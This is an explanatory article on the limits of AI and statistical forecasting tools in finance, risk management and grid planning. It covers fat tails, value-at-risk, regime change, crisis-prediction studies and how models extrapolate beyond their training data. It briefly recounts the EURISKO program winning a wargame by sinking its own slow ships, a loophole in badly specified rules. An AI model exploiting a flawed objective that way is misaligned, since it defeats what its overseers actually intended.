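# Using AI forecasting and decision tools where rare shocks dominate: finance, risk management and planning

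## Shocks, regimes and the tools that forecast them

Banks, insurers, investment funds, electricity grid operators and supply planners have to act before they know what will happen, and many of them use computer models trained on past data to forecast it. A lender might forecast who will repay, and a grid operator how much power a city will draw at six tomorrow evening. On most days the forecasts are close enough that the errors do little harm. But much of the loss over a decade may come from a few days or months, during events such as a market crash, a deep freeze or the closure of a shipping route. Each of these is a *shock*, a sudden event that moves outcomes far outside what recent data would suggest, and the models' training data contain few of them. Using these tools well requires both building better models and deciding how much to rely on them.

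### From past data to a forecast

A forecasting model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, which statisticians call parameters. To train one, an analyst collects past cases for which both the inputs and the outcome are on record. For electricity demand the inputs might be the temperature, the hour and the day of the week, and the outcome is the power that customers drew. In the commonest method a training program starts with arbitrary parameters, computes a forecast for each past case, measures the gap between forecast and outcome, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that shrinks the average gap. It repeats this until the gap stops shrinking. In symbols, with inputs xᵢ, outcomes yᵢ, n past cases, a formula f and parameters θ, the program looks for the θ that minimises

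(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

where L is the penalty for a miss, often the square of the miss. A simple credit scorecard may have a dozen parameters and a large neural network has billions, but the principle is the same.

The analyst then puts today's inputs into the fitted formula. The result may be a single number, a probability (such as a 3% chance of default) or a range of outcomes with a probability for each. All three rest on the assumption that whatever produced the old cases will also produce the new one, and the analyst cannot check that assumption by fitting the formula.

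When a model is fitted by minimizing its average penalty for errors, the influence of shocks depends heavily on how the penalty grows with the size of the miss. Suppose a record of 1,000 days includes three shock days, on which the forecast misses by ten times the usual amount. If the penalty is proportional to the miss, those three days make up about 3% of the total and have little effect on the fit. If the penalty is the square of the miss, they make up about 23% and can pull the parameters away from the values that suit the other 997 days. Analysts often delete such days as outliers, which improves forecasts for ordinary days but leaves the model fitted to a history without shocks.

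### From forecast to decision

A forecast has an effect only when someone uses a rule to act on it. If a bank lends 10,000 for a year to a borrower with an estimated 2% chance of default, and expects to lose 60% of the money in a default, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.60 × 10,000 = 120. If it charges 200 on top of its own costs, it expects to earn 80, ignoring the interest that defaulters never pay. The same arithmetic can set a credit limit, with smaller loans for borrowers who are more likely to default. But if the true chance of default is 6%, the expected loss is 360, and the bank loses an average of 160 on each such loan. The mistake is in the default estimate rather than the pricing rule, but because the bank applies the rule to every applicant, it repeats the mistake across its whole loan book.

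A shop that earns $4 on each unit it sells and loses $1 on each unit left over maximizes its expected profit by stocking enough to meet all demand in 4/(4+1) = 80% of weeks. It therefore needs a forecast of the level that demand stays below in 80% of weeks, not just of average demand. For a hospital that judges a missing dose to be 99 times as bad as a spare one, the same formula gives 99%, and only about one week in 100 weeks of records lies above that level. The worse a shortage is compared with a surplus, the more the decision depends on the part of the forecast with the least data behind it. Grid operators face the same difficulty when they decide how much spare generating capacity to keep ready, as do traders when they decide how large a position they can afford.

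### The tools and who uses them

Credit scoring is among the oldest of these tools. A scoring model estimates an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and repayment history, and the lender uses the estimate to refuse credit or to set a limit or an interest rate. A market-risk engine estimates how much a bank could lose by revaluing its whole trading portfolio under thousands of possible price moves, some copied from past days and others drawn at random from a fitted distribution. Retailers and manufacturers use demand forecasts to place orders. Grid operators forecast load, the total power that customers draw, to decide which plants should generate the next day. Most of these tools use a single model built for one task from one body of data.

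A *time-series foundation model* is a large model pre-trained on many data series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use. Users then apply it to a new series, often with no further training. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos are examples. These models appeal to planners with little historical data of their own, such as a retailer with two months of sales for a new product.

The newest group consists of agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent is a program that pursues a goal with limited human direction. An advisory agent might read company reports and recommend a purchase, while a trading agent might place the order itself. Language models can also produce forecasts of events with almost no precedent. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) compares two estimates of the damage from a 25% US tariff. The Bank of Canada estimated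 6% of GDP. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, built its own model in 12 seconds and estimated 4%, with a range from 1% to 8%. The comparison is good evidence that DeepSeek is fast, but it doesn't show whether its estimate is accurate, because neither forecast is checked against what happened.

How much authority a firm gives such a tool matters at least as much as which tool it buys. Danielsson distinguishes three arrangements. A human *in the loop* makes every decision with the tool's help, a human *on the loop* supervises the tool and can step in, and a human *out of the loop* leaves the tool to act alone. He judges that finance is still largely in the first arrangement and moving towards the second.

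Recent official figures fit that judgement. Press reports of *Where AI risks meet*, a speech by European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde on 1 October 2026, give her figures for the euro area's significant banks, nearly nine in ten of which use generative AI (systems that produce text and other content). They also report that 5% of asset managers let AI make investment recommendations or trades with full or partial autonomy (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*; ECO, *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial*, 2026). Surveys by the EU's financial regulators found that banks apply AI most often to customer support, money-laundering checks, fraud detection and the grouping of clients and transactions, while asset managers use it mainly to support human decisions. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues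 cite these surveys in a policy note that grew out of a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board.

The nine in ten includes any bank whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot, but it may not include a bank that has used statistical scorecards to make loans for thirty years. Danielsson defines "AI" more narrowly, as systems that act as rational maximising agents, and treats machine learning and traditional statistics as separate. He adds that generative AI gets most of the attention, although other types may matter more in finance. The adoption figures therefore probably understate how much finance depends on trained models of all kinds, and they don't measure how much money would move on a bad forecast.

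### Tails, and how to measure a loss

A probability distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome. Its *tail* contains the rare, extreme outcomes at the end. For daily share returns, the tail includes 19 October 1987, when the main US index fell by more than a fifth.

Under the normal (bell-shaped) curve, outcomes quickly become less likely as they become more extreme. A distribution has a *fat tail* when extreme outcomes are far more likely than the normal curve implies. For example, under the normal curve, a daily return more than five standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread of outcomes) below the average should occur on one day in about 3.5 million, or once in some 14,000 years of trading. Under a fat-tailed curve that analysts often use for market returns (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), with the same standard deviation, it should occur on about one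 day in 620, or every two and a half years. The two curves can look much alike in a short, calm record, so a firm that picks the wrong one will hardly notice until a large loss occurs.

Banks summarise the tail with two numbers. *Value-at-risk* (VaR) is the loss that should be exceeded only with a stated small probability, such as on 1% of days. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss on the days when VaR is exceeded. Over 1,000 days, a hypothetical portfolio's ten worst losses, in millions, were 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.5, 3.7, 4.0, 4.6, 6.6 and 15.0, and its eleventh worst was 2.9. Its 1% VaR is 2.9 million, because losses exceeded that amount on ten of the 1,000 days. Its expected shortfall is the average of those ten losses, 5.0 million. If the worst loss were 65 million instead of 15 million, expected shortfall would double to 10 million, but VaR would not change. Expected shortfall does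 reflect the size of the worst losses, but in both cases more than half of it comes from just three days.

### Regimes, and when they end

Both measures assume that the coming days will resemble the past ones. A *regime* is a period in which the relations between the quantities a model uses stay roughly stable. From about 2000 to 2021, US government bonds tended to gain value when shares fell, so a fund could hold bonds to offset some of its losses on shares. A *regime change* is a break in those relations, after which a model fitted to earlier data is misleading. In 2022, inflation drove interest rates up and shares and bonds fell together, so bonds no longer offset losses on shares.

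*Distribution shift* means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A regime change is one cause, but there are milder ones. If a lender trains a scorecard on salaried employees and then applies it to freelancers, the mix of applicants has changed, even if income and debt still affect repayment as before.

### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

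In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight drew a distinction that much of the later writing on shocks starts from. He called a situation *risk* when people know the probabilities and *uncertainty* when they do not.

Knight recognised two ways of knowing a probability. Someone can calculate it from the set-up, as with a fair die, or count cases, as an insurer does who cannot tell which house will burn but knows what share of many similar houses will. In one of his examples, a champagne producer loses a nearly constant proportion of bottles to bursting, so the producer can treat the breakage as a cost and include it in the price. He contrasted this with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the works. The manufacturer can form an opinion about how the expansion will turn out, and even about how far to trust that opinion, but has no group of similar expansions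 in which to count the successes. Knight thought that most business decisions are of this sort. He traced profit to them, since a firm can insure against a measurable risk or build it into its costs.

The main question is whether there are enough cases that are similar enough to count together. A trained model needs such cases too, because it is in effect a very elaborate way of counting.

Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, rejected this distinction. They held that a person's choices among bets reveal a probability for any event, however singular. On their view, the manufacturer has a probability after all, and Knight's second category is empty. They have a point, since anyone who must act can be pressed into naming odds. But how far to trust a model depends on whether its odds can be checked against outcomes. An insurer can compare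 its fire rate with next year's fires, but nobody can run that check on the odds of a single expansion.

Danielsson classifies financial crises as uncertainty because each is unique in its details. But he also says they all share the same fundamentals, including heavy borrowing, trouble raising cash and positions that outsiders cannot see. A supervisor can therefore recognise a fragile system without being able to give the date or probability of its collapse.

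### Three kinds of surprise

Knight distinguished what people can measure from what they cannot. Anyone who works with a model also needs to know how an event departs from the data, because the remedy depends on the kind of departure.

A shock may be *a rare event of a known kind*. An insurer may have no record of a major hurricane striking a particular city, but it has storm records for the whole coast and engineers' estimates of how wind damages roofs. Its estimate of the probability will be rough, but the relation between wind and damage may well hold, and more data, including data from elsewhere, will improve the estimate.

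A shock may be *a change in the relations between variables*. In 2020 unemployment jumped in many countries, but government support held loan defaults down, so models that predicted defaults from unemployment forecast losses that did not occur. Banks had tracked both quantities for decades. A longer history is of little use in such a case, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a relation that no longer holds.

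A shock may also be *an event nobody had described*, for which the model has no variable. Lagarde's speech gives a possible example. In June 2026, according to The Brussels Times, a US export-control directive covering two advanced AI models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off Europe. Access to one model returned weeks later, while the other stayed limited to organisations vetted by the US administration. A bank's record of operational losses would include fraud, fire and failed software, but very likely not this. Someone had probably imagined it, so "nobody" here means nobody whose description had reached the model or the plan. Once such an event has happened, it joins the known kinds. Generative AI might help describe such events beforehand. Cecchetti and colleagues say it may increase the ability to make predictions outside historical experience, but they expect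 those predictions to be untested and noisy.

Real crises mix the three. Before 2008, lenders knew that house prices could fall and had seen it happen in individual US regions. Then prices fell across the country, and mortgages that had seemed independent defaulted together. The insurer AIG had also built up exposures that, as Cecchetti and colleagues note, were mostly invisible even to the firms that had contracts with it. When AIG got into trouble, those firms rushed to close their positions.

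## Deciding which decisions can rest on a model

Before a firm bases a decision on a model, it should check how many of the relevant events the model's data contain. The amount of data is a poor guide to this. A bank may store millions of prices without a single example of the event that would ruin it, while a much smaller file of card payments may contain thousands of frauds.

### Counting the events that matter

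The typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, take this figure from a crisis database by Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia. If the chance is the same every year and does not depend on the year before, a ten-year data set has a (42/43)¹⁰ ≈ 79% chance of containing no crisis, and a thirty-year data set has a 49% chance. A bank would need 128 years of home-country records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one crisis in them.

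A record without crises is also weak evidence that crises are rare. Even if the chance of a crisis were 20% a year, about one decade in nine would pass without one.

Fraud is very different. If a card issuer handles ten million payments a month and one in a thousand is fraudulent, it collects 10,000 examples every month. It also finds out quickly which payments were fraudulent, because customers complain.

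The same data can be enough for one decision and nearly useless for another. Ten years of daily returns cover about 2,500 trading days. Losses should exceed a correct 1% value-at-risk on around 25 of those days, and a correct 0.1% value-at-risk on two or three. That is some evidence for setting everyday trading limits, but very little for deciding how much capital would cover the worst day in forty years. Danielsson adds that prices observed in ordinary trading don't show how far the market would move if someone had to sell a very large position.

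Counting also requires the analyst to know which data to look at. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that regulators learned only after 2008 that they should have been tracking how banks packaged subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) into complex securities, and which slices the banks kept. Before the crisis, many other data series looked just as important.

### How much the assumed tail matters

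When a record has too few extreme days to estimate their probability by counting, analysts fit a curve to the available data and use it to estimate that probability. The choice of curve largely determines the answer. For a daily fall of five standard deviations, Student's t with three degrees of freedom gives a probability more than 5,000 times that of the normal curve, and the gap widens for larger falls. Under the t curve, a fall of ten standard deviations occurs about once every 19 years and a fall of twenty about once every 150 years, while under the normal curve even a fall of ten is unlikely to occur in the lifetime of the universe.

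The reason is how fast each tail shrinks. Far out on this t curve, doubling the size of a loss divides its probability by about eight. Under the normal curve, each doubling divides the probability by a larger factor than the last.

A record can rule out the normal curve much more easily than the t curve. A single fall of ten standard deviations is almost conclusive evidence against the normal curve. But if the t curve is correct, there is a 20% chance that 1,000 days will include no fall of even five standard deviations, and a 59% chance that ten years will include no fall of ten. So a firm that sees no extreme days can't conclude that its tail is thin.

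### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory lets an analyst estimate the tail without choosing a curve for the whole distribution. It rests on a theorem that August Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands proved in the 1970s. For a wide class of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow one formula, the generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Given that a loss exceeds the threshold, the probability that it does so by more than an amount y is about

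(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale of the excess losses and ξ (xi) sets the shape of the tail. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β), which shrinks quickly. A positive ξ means a fat tail, and the t curve above has ξ = 1/3. The variance is infinite when ξ is at least 1/2, and the average is also infinite when ξ is at least 1.

To use the formula, the analyst picks a threshold, fits β and ξ to the losses above it, and multiplies the result by the share of days on which losses exceed the threshold. Take again the hypothetical portfolio whose ten worst losses in 1,000 days ran from 3.0 million to 15.0 million. With a threshold of 2.9 million, the excesses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.7, 3.7 and 12.1 million. A standard fitting method (probability-weighted moments) gives β ≈ 0.70 and ξ ≈ 0.67. The loss to expect on one day in 10,000, or about once in forty years,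 is the one that solves

0.01 × (1 + 0.67y/0.70)^(−1/0.67) = 0.0001

The answer is y ≈ 21.6, which means a total loss of about 24.5 million. The theory makes it possible to estimate losses larger than any on record, using the largest recorded losses rather than the many ordinary days.

The estimate is fragile, though. If the 15 million loss had not yet happened, the same method applied to the other 999 days would give ξ ≈ 0.30 and a forty-year loss of about 9.5 million. On that fit, a loss of 15 million or more should occur about once in 200 years, compared with once in 18 years when the day is included. Practitioners therefore try to use far more than ten excesses, often a hundred or more. But they can only get more by lowering the threshold, and if they lower it too far, they include ordinary days to which the formula doesn't apply.

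The method also needs a stable regime, because it treats all the excesses as draws from the same distribution. Analysts can handle some departures from this. Large market moves come in clusters, for example, so analysts often model the changing volatility first and apply the formula to what remains. They can't do this for a regime that has not begun. From September 2011 the Swiss National Bank refused to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs. By the end of 2014 an analyst could have collected more than 800 trading days of exchange rates and fitted a tail to the largest moves, but those moves were no guide to what would happen without the floor. On 15 January 2015 the bank dropped it, and the euro lost well over a tenth of its value against the franc in a day.

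### Why averages settle slowly

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that people trust averages far too early, even when the regime holds. Under the law of large numbers, a sample's average approaches the true average as the sample grows, but this may take longer than anyone's working life.

When the variance is finite, an analyst needs four times as much data to halve the typical error of an average. If an insurer's claims follow an 80/20 Pareto curve, in which the largest fifth of claims make up four fifths of the cost, the variance is infinite and the insurer needs about 150 times as much data to halve the error. About nine in ten of these claims are smaller than the true average claim, so until a giant claim arrives, the insurer's own average will usually be too low and the business will look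 more profitable than it is.

Taleb advises estimating the shape of the tail first and deriving the average from it, and worrying more about exposure than about probabilities. But many quantities have thinner tails than the ones he has in mind. Most estimates for daily share returns imply a finite variance, so their averages converge at the usual rate in the long run. An insurer can also cap what it pays on each claim, which limits how far one event can move the average. A model's past average error deserves the same suspicion as an average insurance claim if a few large misses cause most of the damage.

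### Six questions before handing over a task

Data are only one of the things to check. Danielsson and Uthemann propose six questions about any task a financial authority might give to AI, and a firm can ask them too. They rate tasks from routine to extreme. The columns below show their ratings for fraud and compliance, risk management at individual firms, and global systemic crises.

| Question | Fraud screening | Daily market risk | Crisis response |
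|---|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data? | Ample | Ample | Very little or none |
| How much do the rules change? | Very little | Very little | Completely |
| Are the objectives clear? | Yes | Mostly | Complex and conflicting |
| Who has the authority to decide? | One body | One body | Several, in different countries |
| Is it clear who is responsible for mistakes? | Mostly | Yes | Unclear even afterwards |
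| How bad are mistakes? | Small | Moderate | Very severe |

Fraud screening is the easy case. If the model wrongly blocks a payment, the customer rings the bank, and if it misses a theft, the bank usually loses one modest sum. Fraud screening rates well on changing rules even though thieves change their methods as soon as a bank blocks the old ones, because the bank soon has plenty of examples of the new methods and can retrain its model.

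Data on daily market risk are ample for ordinary days but not for extreme ones. Danielsson and Uthemann partly address this by separating two sources of risk. *Exogenous* risk is what statisticians can measure from past prices. *Endogenous* risk comes from how market participants react to each other, and becomes visible only under extreme stress. They think supervisors of individual firms can usually treat risk as exogenous without much harm, but anyone who does so when judging the stability of the whole system will be seriously misled. So a bank could reasonably let its risk engine set daily limits for each trading desk without treating the engine's figures as evidence that the bank would survive a crisis.

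Crisis response does badly on every question. Governments may change the law in the middle of a crisis, as Switzerland did in 2023 to deal with the failing bank Credit Suisse. Ministers, central bankers and private firms have different aims, and sometimes reveal information they had kept private. They may also settle on a new solution, as Sweden did in 1992 when it split failing banks into a "good bank" and a "bad bank", an approach other countries later copied. A model can't be used to find the best action until someone has set an objective, and in a crisis the people in charge are still arguing about the objective.

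A badly specified objective can produce absurd results, even in a game. In the 1980s EURISKO, a program built by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, beat human opponents in a naval wargame partly by sinking its own slowest ships to keep the fleet manoeuvrable. The rules allowed this because their writers had not imagined anyone would do it. A bank that tells a system to minimise losses in a crisis could get an equally unwelcome answer, such as refusing to lend to anyone.

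The six questions come without a rule for combining the answers, but it seems sensible to consider data and consequences together. A firm can tolerate limited data when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and it can accept severe consequences when it has extensive relevant experience, as with the automatic landing of airliners. When data are limited and the consequences are severe, the firm has a good reason to refuse to rest the decision on a model.

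The answers can also change with conditions, even when the task is the same. A grid operator may use one program to forecast demand on an ordinary winter day and during a record freeze, but the program has thousands of examples of ordinary days and perhaps none of a record freeze. So it makes more sense to approve a model for a stated range of conditions than for a department or a job.

### Trust earned on easy cases

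In banking, *wrong-way risk* is risk that grows just when it is most harmful. For example, a bank might buy insurance against a government's default from another bank in the same country. If the government defaults, the insurer may well fail too.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, describe an AI version of the "Peter principle", which predicts that organisations will promote people to the level of their incompetence. A system does well on simple, repetitive tasks, so managers give it harder ones until it has a job it can't do. But managers came to trust the system because of its performance in normal times, and its most important decisions come in a crisis, for which it has little relevant data.

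Some of the missing information can't be collected in advance, because how a crisis unfolds depends on what central banks, politicians and other firms do in response. Danielsson and Uthemann note that policymakers like to keep their intentions vague, that even they don't know what they will do until they see the circumstances, and that the people in charge change.

Relying on the system can also make the eventual loss larger. Margins are the deposits that traders must put up to cover possible losses. If an AI system sets them too low because its data come from a calm period, traders can afford larger positions and have more to lose when the calm ends.

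A calculation shows why managers may not notice. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions. In 9,990 of them a mistake costs 1,000, and the system is right 99% of the time. In the other ten a mistake costs 10 million, and the system is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 98.95%, which would look excellent in a report to the board, but its expected losses are about 100,000 from the routine decisions and 50 million from the ten rare ones. If managers reported the two groups separately, they would see the problem, although with only ten rare decisions it might take them a long time to be sure.

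Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that firms will keep the usual promise to have a person make every important decision if competitors gain speed and cut costs by breaking it. Their paper doesn't test this prediction about incentives, or measure whether AI systems do worse as decisions become more important. The argument that they do worse is still persuasive where rare decisions differ in kind from routine ones, because success on routine cases is then not evidence about the rare ones. It is weaker where the decisions differ only in size. People can also earn trust in calm times and fail in a crisis, and Danielsson and Uthemann say in their 2023 paper that human officials struggle with crises for many of the same reasons as AI does.

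### Can models predict financial crises?

The best evidence against this pessimism comes from researchers who enlarge the record by pooling countries and going back further in time. In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, a study that began at the Bank of England, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) used annual data on 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016 to try to identify the one or two years before a crisis. They excluded the world wars, the late 1930s, years with missing figures, and each crisis year and the four years after it, which left 1,249 country-years. Of these, 95 came just before one of 49 crises.

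The researchers gave each model twelve economic measures, including credit growth and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates). They split the data at random into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated the procedure at least 100 times. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen pre-crisis year than to a randomly chosen calm one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best method, which averages hundreds of partly random decision trees, scored 0.870. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for this job, scored 0.822, and a single decision tree scored 0.759.

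The false alarms matter more to anyone who has to act. When Bluwstein and colleagues set both models to catch 80% of the pre-crisis years, the best method gave false alarms in 18% of calm years, compared with 31% for logistic regression. Even with this large improvement, nearly three in four of its alarms would be false, because the data contain 1,154 calm years, which would produce about 208 false alarms against 76 correct ones.

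The test was also easier than real forecasting. Because the split was random, the models could train on later crises before "predicting" earlier ones, and a model tested on France in 2006 might have trained on Britain in 2006. The researchers chose this design because the data contain too few crises to reliably compare forecasts that use only past data, though they report that their main results generally hold in that kind of test too. They also cite a contrary finding by Beutel and colleagues, who used quarterly data from after 1970 and found that logistic regression consistently beat machine learning.

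Fouliard, Howell and Rey (2021), in *Answering the Queen*, tackled the harder problem of forecasting crises before they happen. They combined 26 forecasting models and updated the weight on each as results came in. In the basic version of their preferred method, a model's weight is proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is its total past error and η controls how quickly the weights respond. They tried to identify the twelve quarters before a crisis, which would give regulators time to act. Regulators need several quarters to decide on an increase in required capital, and banks then typically get a year to comply. The long horizon also slows the learning, since nobody can tell whether a quarter was "pre-crisis" until three years have passed.

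For France, Fouliard and colleagues trained the models on data up to 2001, which included the crisis of the early 1990s, and tested the combination on 2002 to 2019. The estimated probability rose sharply at the start of 2005, three years before the crisis began, and the AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.79 for a simple average of the models. But that test used economic figures that statistical agencies had revised after first publishing them. When the researchers used only figures available at the time, without the credit and housing data, the AUC fell to 0.84. The warning still came in 2005, but there were false alarms in 2014 and 2018.

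Even 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because the thirteen pre-crisis quarters in the French test period all belong to one systemic crisis. The method also needs an earlier crisis to learn from, so the researchers didn't report a test for the United States, where the 2008 crisis started. They say the method can't predict a kind of crisis that has never happened. A crisis that began with a cyber-attack would be an example, unless its build-up resembled that of earlier crises.

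Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) cite this research but are unpersuaded. They accept that AI can help to identify stress and to analyse crises afterwards, but they expect it to be little help with prediction, because the precise mechanism differs each time. The French result counts against the strongest form of that claim, since a system trained on a property slump in the 1990s gave warning of the 2008 crisis. Both crises followed booms in credit and property, the sort of weakness that Danielsson and Uthemann say all crises share, and the system detected that weakness without identifying the mechanism.

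Some decisions require knowing only that the financial system is vulnerable. A regulator can make banks hold more capital during a credit boom without knowing which bank will fail or when. At Bluwstein and colleagues' rates, there are about 3.7 alarms for every correct one, so a precaution that costs 1 billion each time is worth taking if it saves more than 3.7 billion when a crisis follows. With logistic regression, it would have to save 5.7 billion. If the regulator set the best model to catch only 70% of pre-crisis years, there would be false alarms in 10% of calm years, and the precaution would have to save only 2.7 billion.

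Even when a model forecasts a shock well, someone still has to take the precaution. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) argues that AI won't end financial crises, partly because governments are unwilling to give up growth today to prevent instability years later. A better forecast does little to change that. A model that signals danger at some point in the next three years is also almost no help to a bank deciding whether to sell its bonds this afternoon.

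## How models behave outside their training data

A trained model returns an answer for any input, however far it is from the training data. Unless the developers have added a check, the answer doesn't show that the input was unusual. The answer to such an input depends on the type of model, and for several common types an analyst can work it out in advance.

### Trees go flat, networks go straight

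Suppose a grid operator forecasts peak winter demand from the temperature. Demand is 50 gigawatts (GW) at 0°C and rises by 1 GW for each degree colder. Below −10°C, heat pumps can't keep houses warm by themselves, so electric backup heaters switch on and each further degree adds 3 GW. The operator's records only cover temperatures from 10°C down to −10°C, so they don't show this steeper rise.

A decision tree sorts past days into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, then forecasts the average outcome of the group that a new day falls into. If each group covers three whole degrees, the coldest one contains the days at −8°C, −9°C and −10°C, with an average demand of 59 GW. Every colder day also falls into that group, so the tree forecasts 59 GW at −11°C and at −30°C. A random forest, which averages many trees, can never forecast more than the largest outcome in its training data. Boosted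 trees, which add up many small corrections, also give a constant forecast beyond the last split. The best crisis predictor in Bluwstein and colleagues' work was an average of trees, so it would give a credit boom twice as large as any on record the same score as the largest one, other things being equal.

Many neural networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which return zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The graph of a ReLU is therefore two straight lines that meet at a kink. A network combines many ReLUs, so its output is a chain of straight pieces with a finite number of kinks. Beyond the last kink, the output follows a single straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved that the output of very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, quickly approaches a straight line outside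 the training range. If the operator's network has learned the right slope near −10°C, its output will continue at 1 GW per degree.

| Temperature | True demand | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5°C | 55 GW | 56 GW | 55 GW |
| −10°C | 60 GW | 59 GW | 60 GW |
| −12°C | 66 GW | 59 GW | 62 GW |
| −15°C | 75 GW | 59 GW | 65 GW |
| −20°C | 90 GW | 59 GW | 70 GW |

The network does better than the tree here only because demand keeps rising beyond the data. If demand had levelled off at 60 GW, perhaps because every heater was already running, the tree would have been nearly right and the network 10 GW too high at −20°C. The records fit both possibilities equally well, so testing on them can't show which model to prefer. An engineer who knows how heat pumps work could add a term for the backup heaters. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their designers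 build the right kind of curve into the inputs or the structure, but choosing that curve takes knowledge from outside the records.

### Why squared error mutes extremes

A model can have exactly the right relation between temperature and demand and still understate a coming extreme. Suppose that, five days ahead, there is a 90% chance of −5°C, with demand of 55 GW, and a 10% chance of −20°C, with demand of 90 GW. If the operator trained the model to minimise squared error, its best single forecast m is the one that minimises

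0.9 × (55 − m)² + 0.1 × (90 − m)²

The value of m that minimizes the expected squared error is the mean, 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 90 = 58.5 GW. This holds for any distribution, because the expected squared error equals the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between m and the mean, and m affects only the second part.

Suppose a grid operator with 75 GW of generating capacity faces a 10% chance of a freeze that would raise demand from 55 GW to 90 GW. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the mean, 58.5 GW, which matches neither outcome and is well below capacity. Its forecast passes 75 GW only once the probability of the freeze exceeds 57%, which may be too late to bring more plants into service. A model trained to minimise absolute error is even less useful, because it forecasts the median, 55 GW, which doesn't reflect the possible freeze at all. A probabilistic forecast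 would show a 10% chance of 90 GW from the start.

When a model that forecasts weather maps puts a narrow band of heavy rain slightly out of place, the error counts twice, once where the rain fell and once where the model wrongly put it. A blurred band with a lower peak scores better, so training pushes the model towards blurred forecasts that understate the heaviest rain.

### Removing the strongest storms

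Weather allows a much better test of how models behave outside their training data than finance does, because record-breaking weather occurs somewhere on Earth so often that researchers can collect thousands of cases. Insurers and grid operators also rely on the forecasts. Traditional weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models learn from past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Developers typically train a neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, then feed each output back in as the next input. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report the cleanest test of such a model outside its training data in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically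 possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

The researchers chose FourCastNet, which takes relatively little computing power to retrain, and created gray swans by removing strong storms from its training data for 1979 to 2015. They removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this took out roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five, and a quarter of the data overall. As a control, they trained other versions after removing a random quarter of the data but keeping all the strong storms. They then tested every version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa.

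The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, if a little too weak. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. When started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Before Hurricane Lee in 2023, it would have led forecasters to expect a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that anything was wrong. FourCastNet is far more complicated than the networks in Xu and colleagues' proof, and its forecasts in this test levelled off as a decision tree's do.

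The standard scores did not show the problem. The version trained without strong storms did about as well as the full version on global weather, weak cyclones and even the tracks of strong cyclones. A buyer comparing their average accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either.

The result was better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean. A version trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still forecast that storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 it did about as well as the full version. It could learn from Atlantic storms, which work the same way. The many low-pressure storms from the middle latitudes in the training data did not help. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. The two types also differ in how pressure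 relates to wind.

Evidence is mixed on whether accurate AI weather models have learned the laws of physics and will therefore extrapolate. Even the full version of FourCastNet violated a basic balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a cyclone. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible, because small errors grow explosively when friction and mixing run in reverse, yet one model was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The researchers attribute both the models' accuracy and their unphysical behaviour to training data that leave out small, fast processes.

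Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of storm, and they say models may be able to learn some other extremes from weaker examples. They expect newer models that learn in the same way to have the same failure. If they are right, this also matters to insurers, who might want to estimate a once-in-500-years loss by having an AI model generate thousands of years of artificial weather, which takes little computation. But if the model can't produce storms stronger than those in a forty-year record, the extra years add little information about the worst storms. The researchers suggest simulating stronger storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data.

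### Dubai's rain in April 2024

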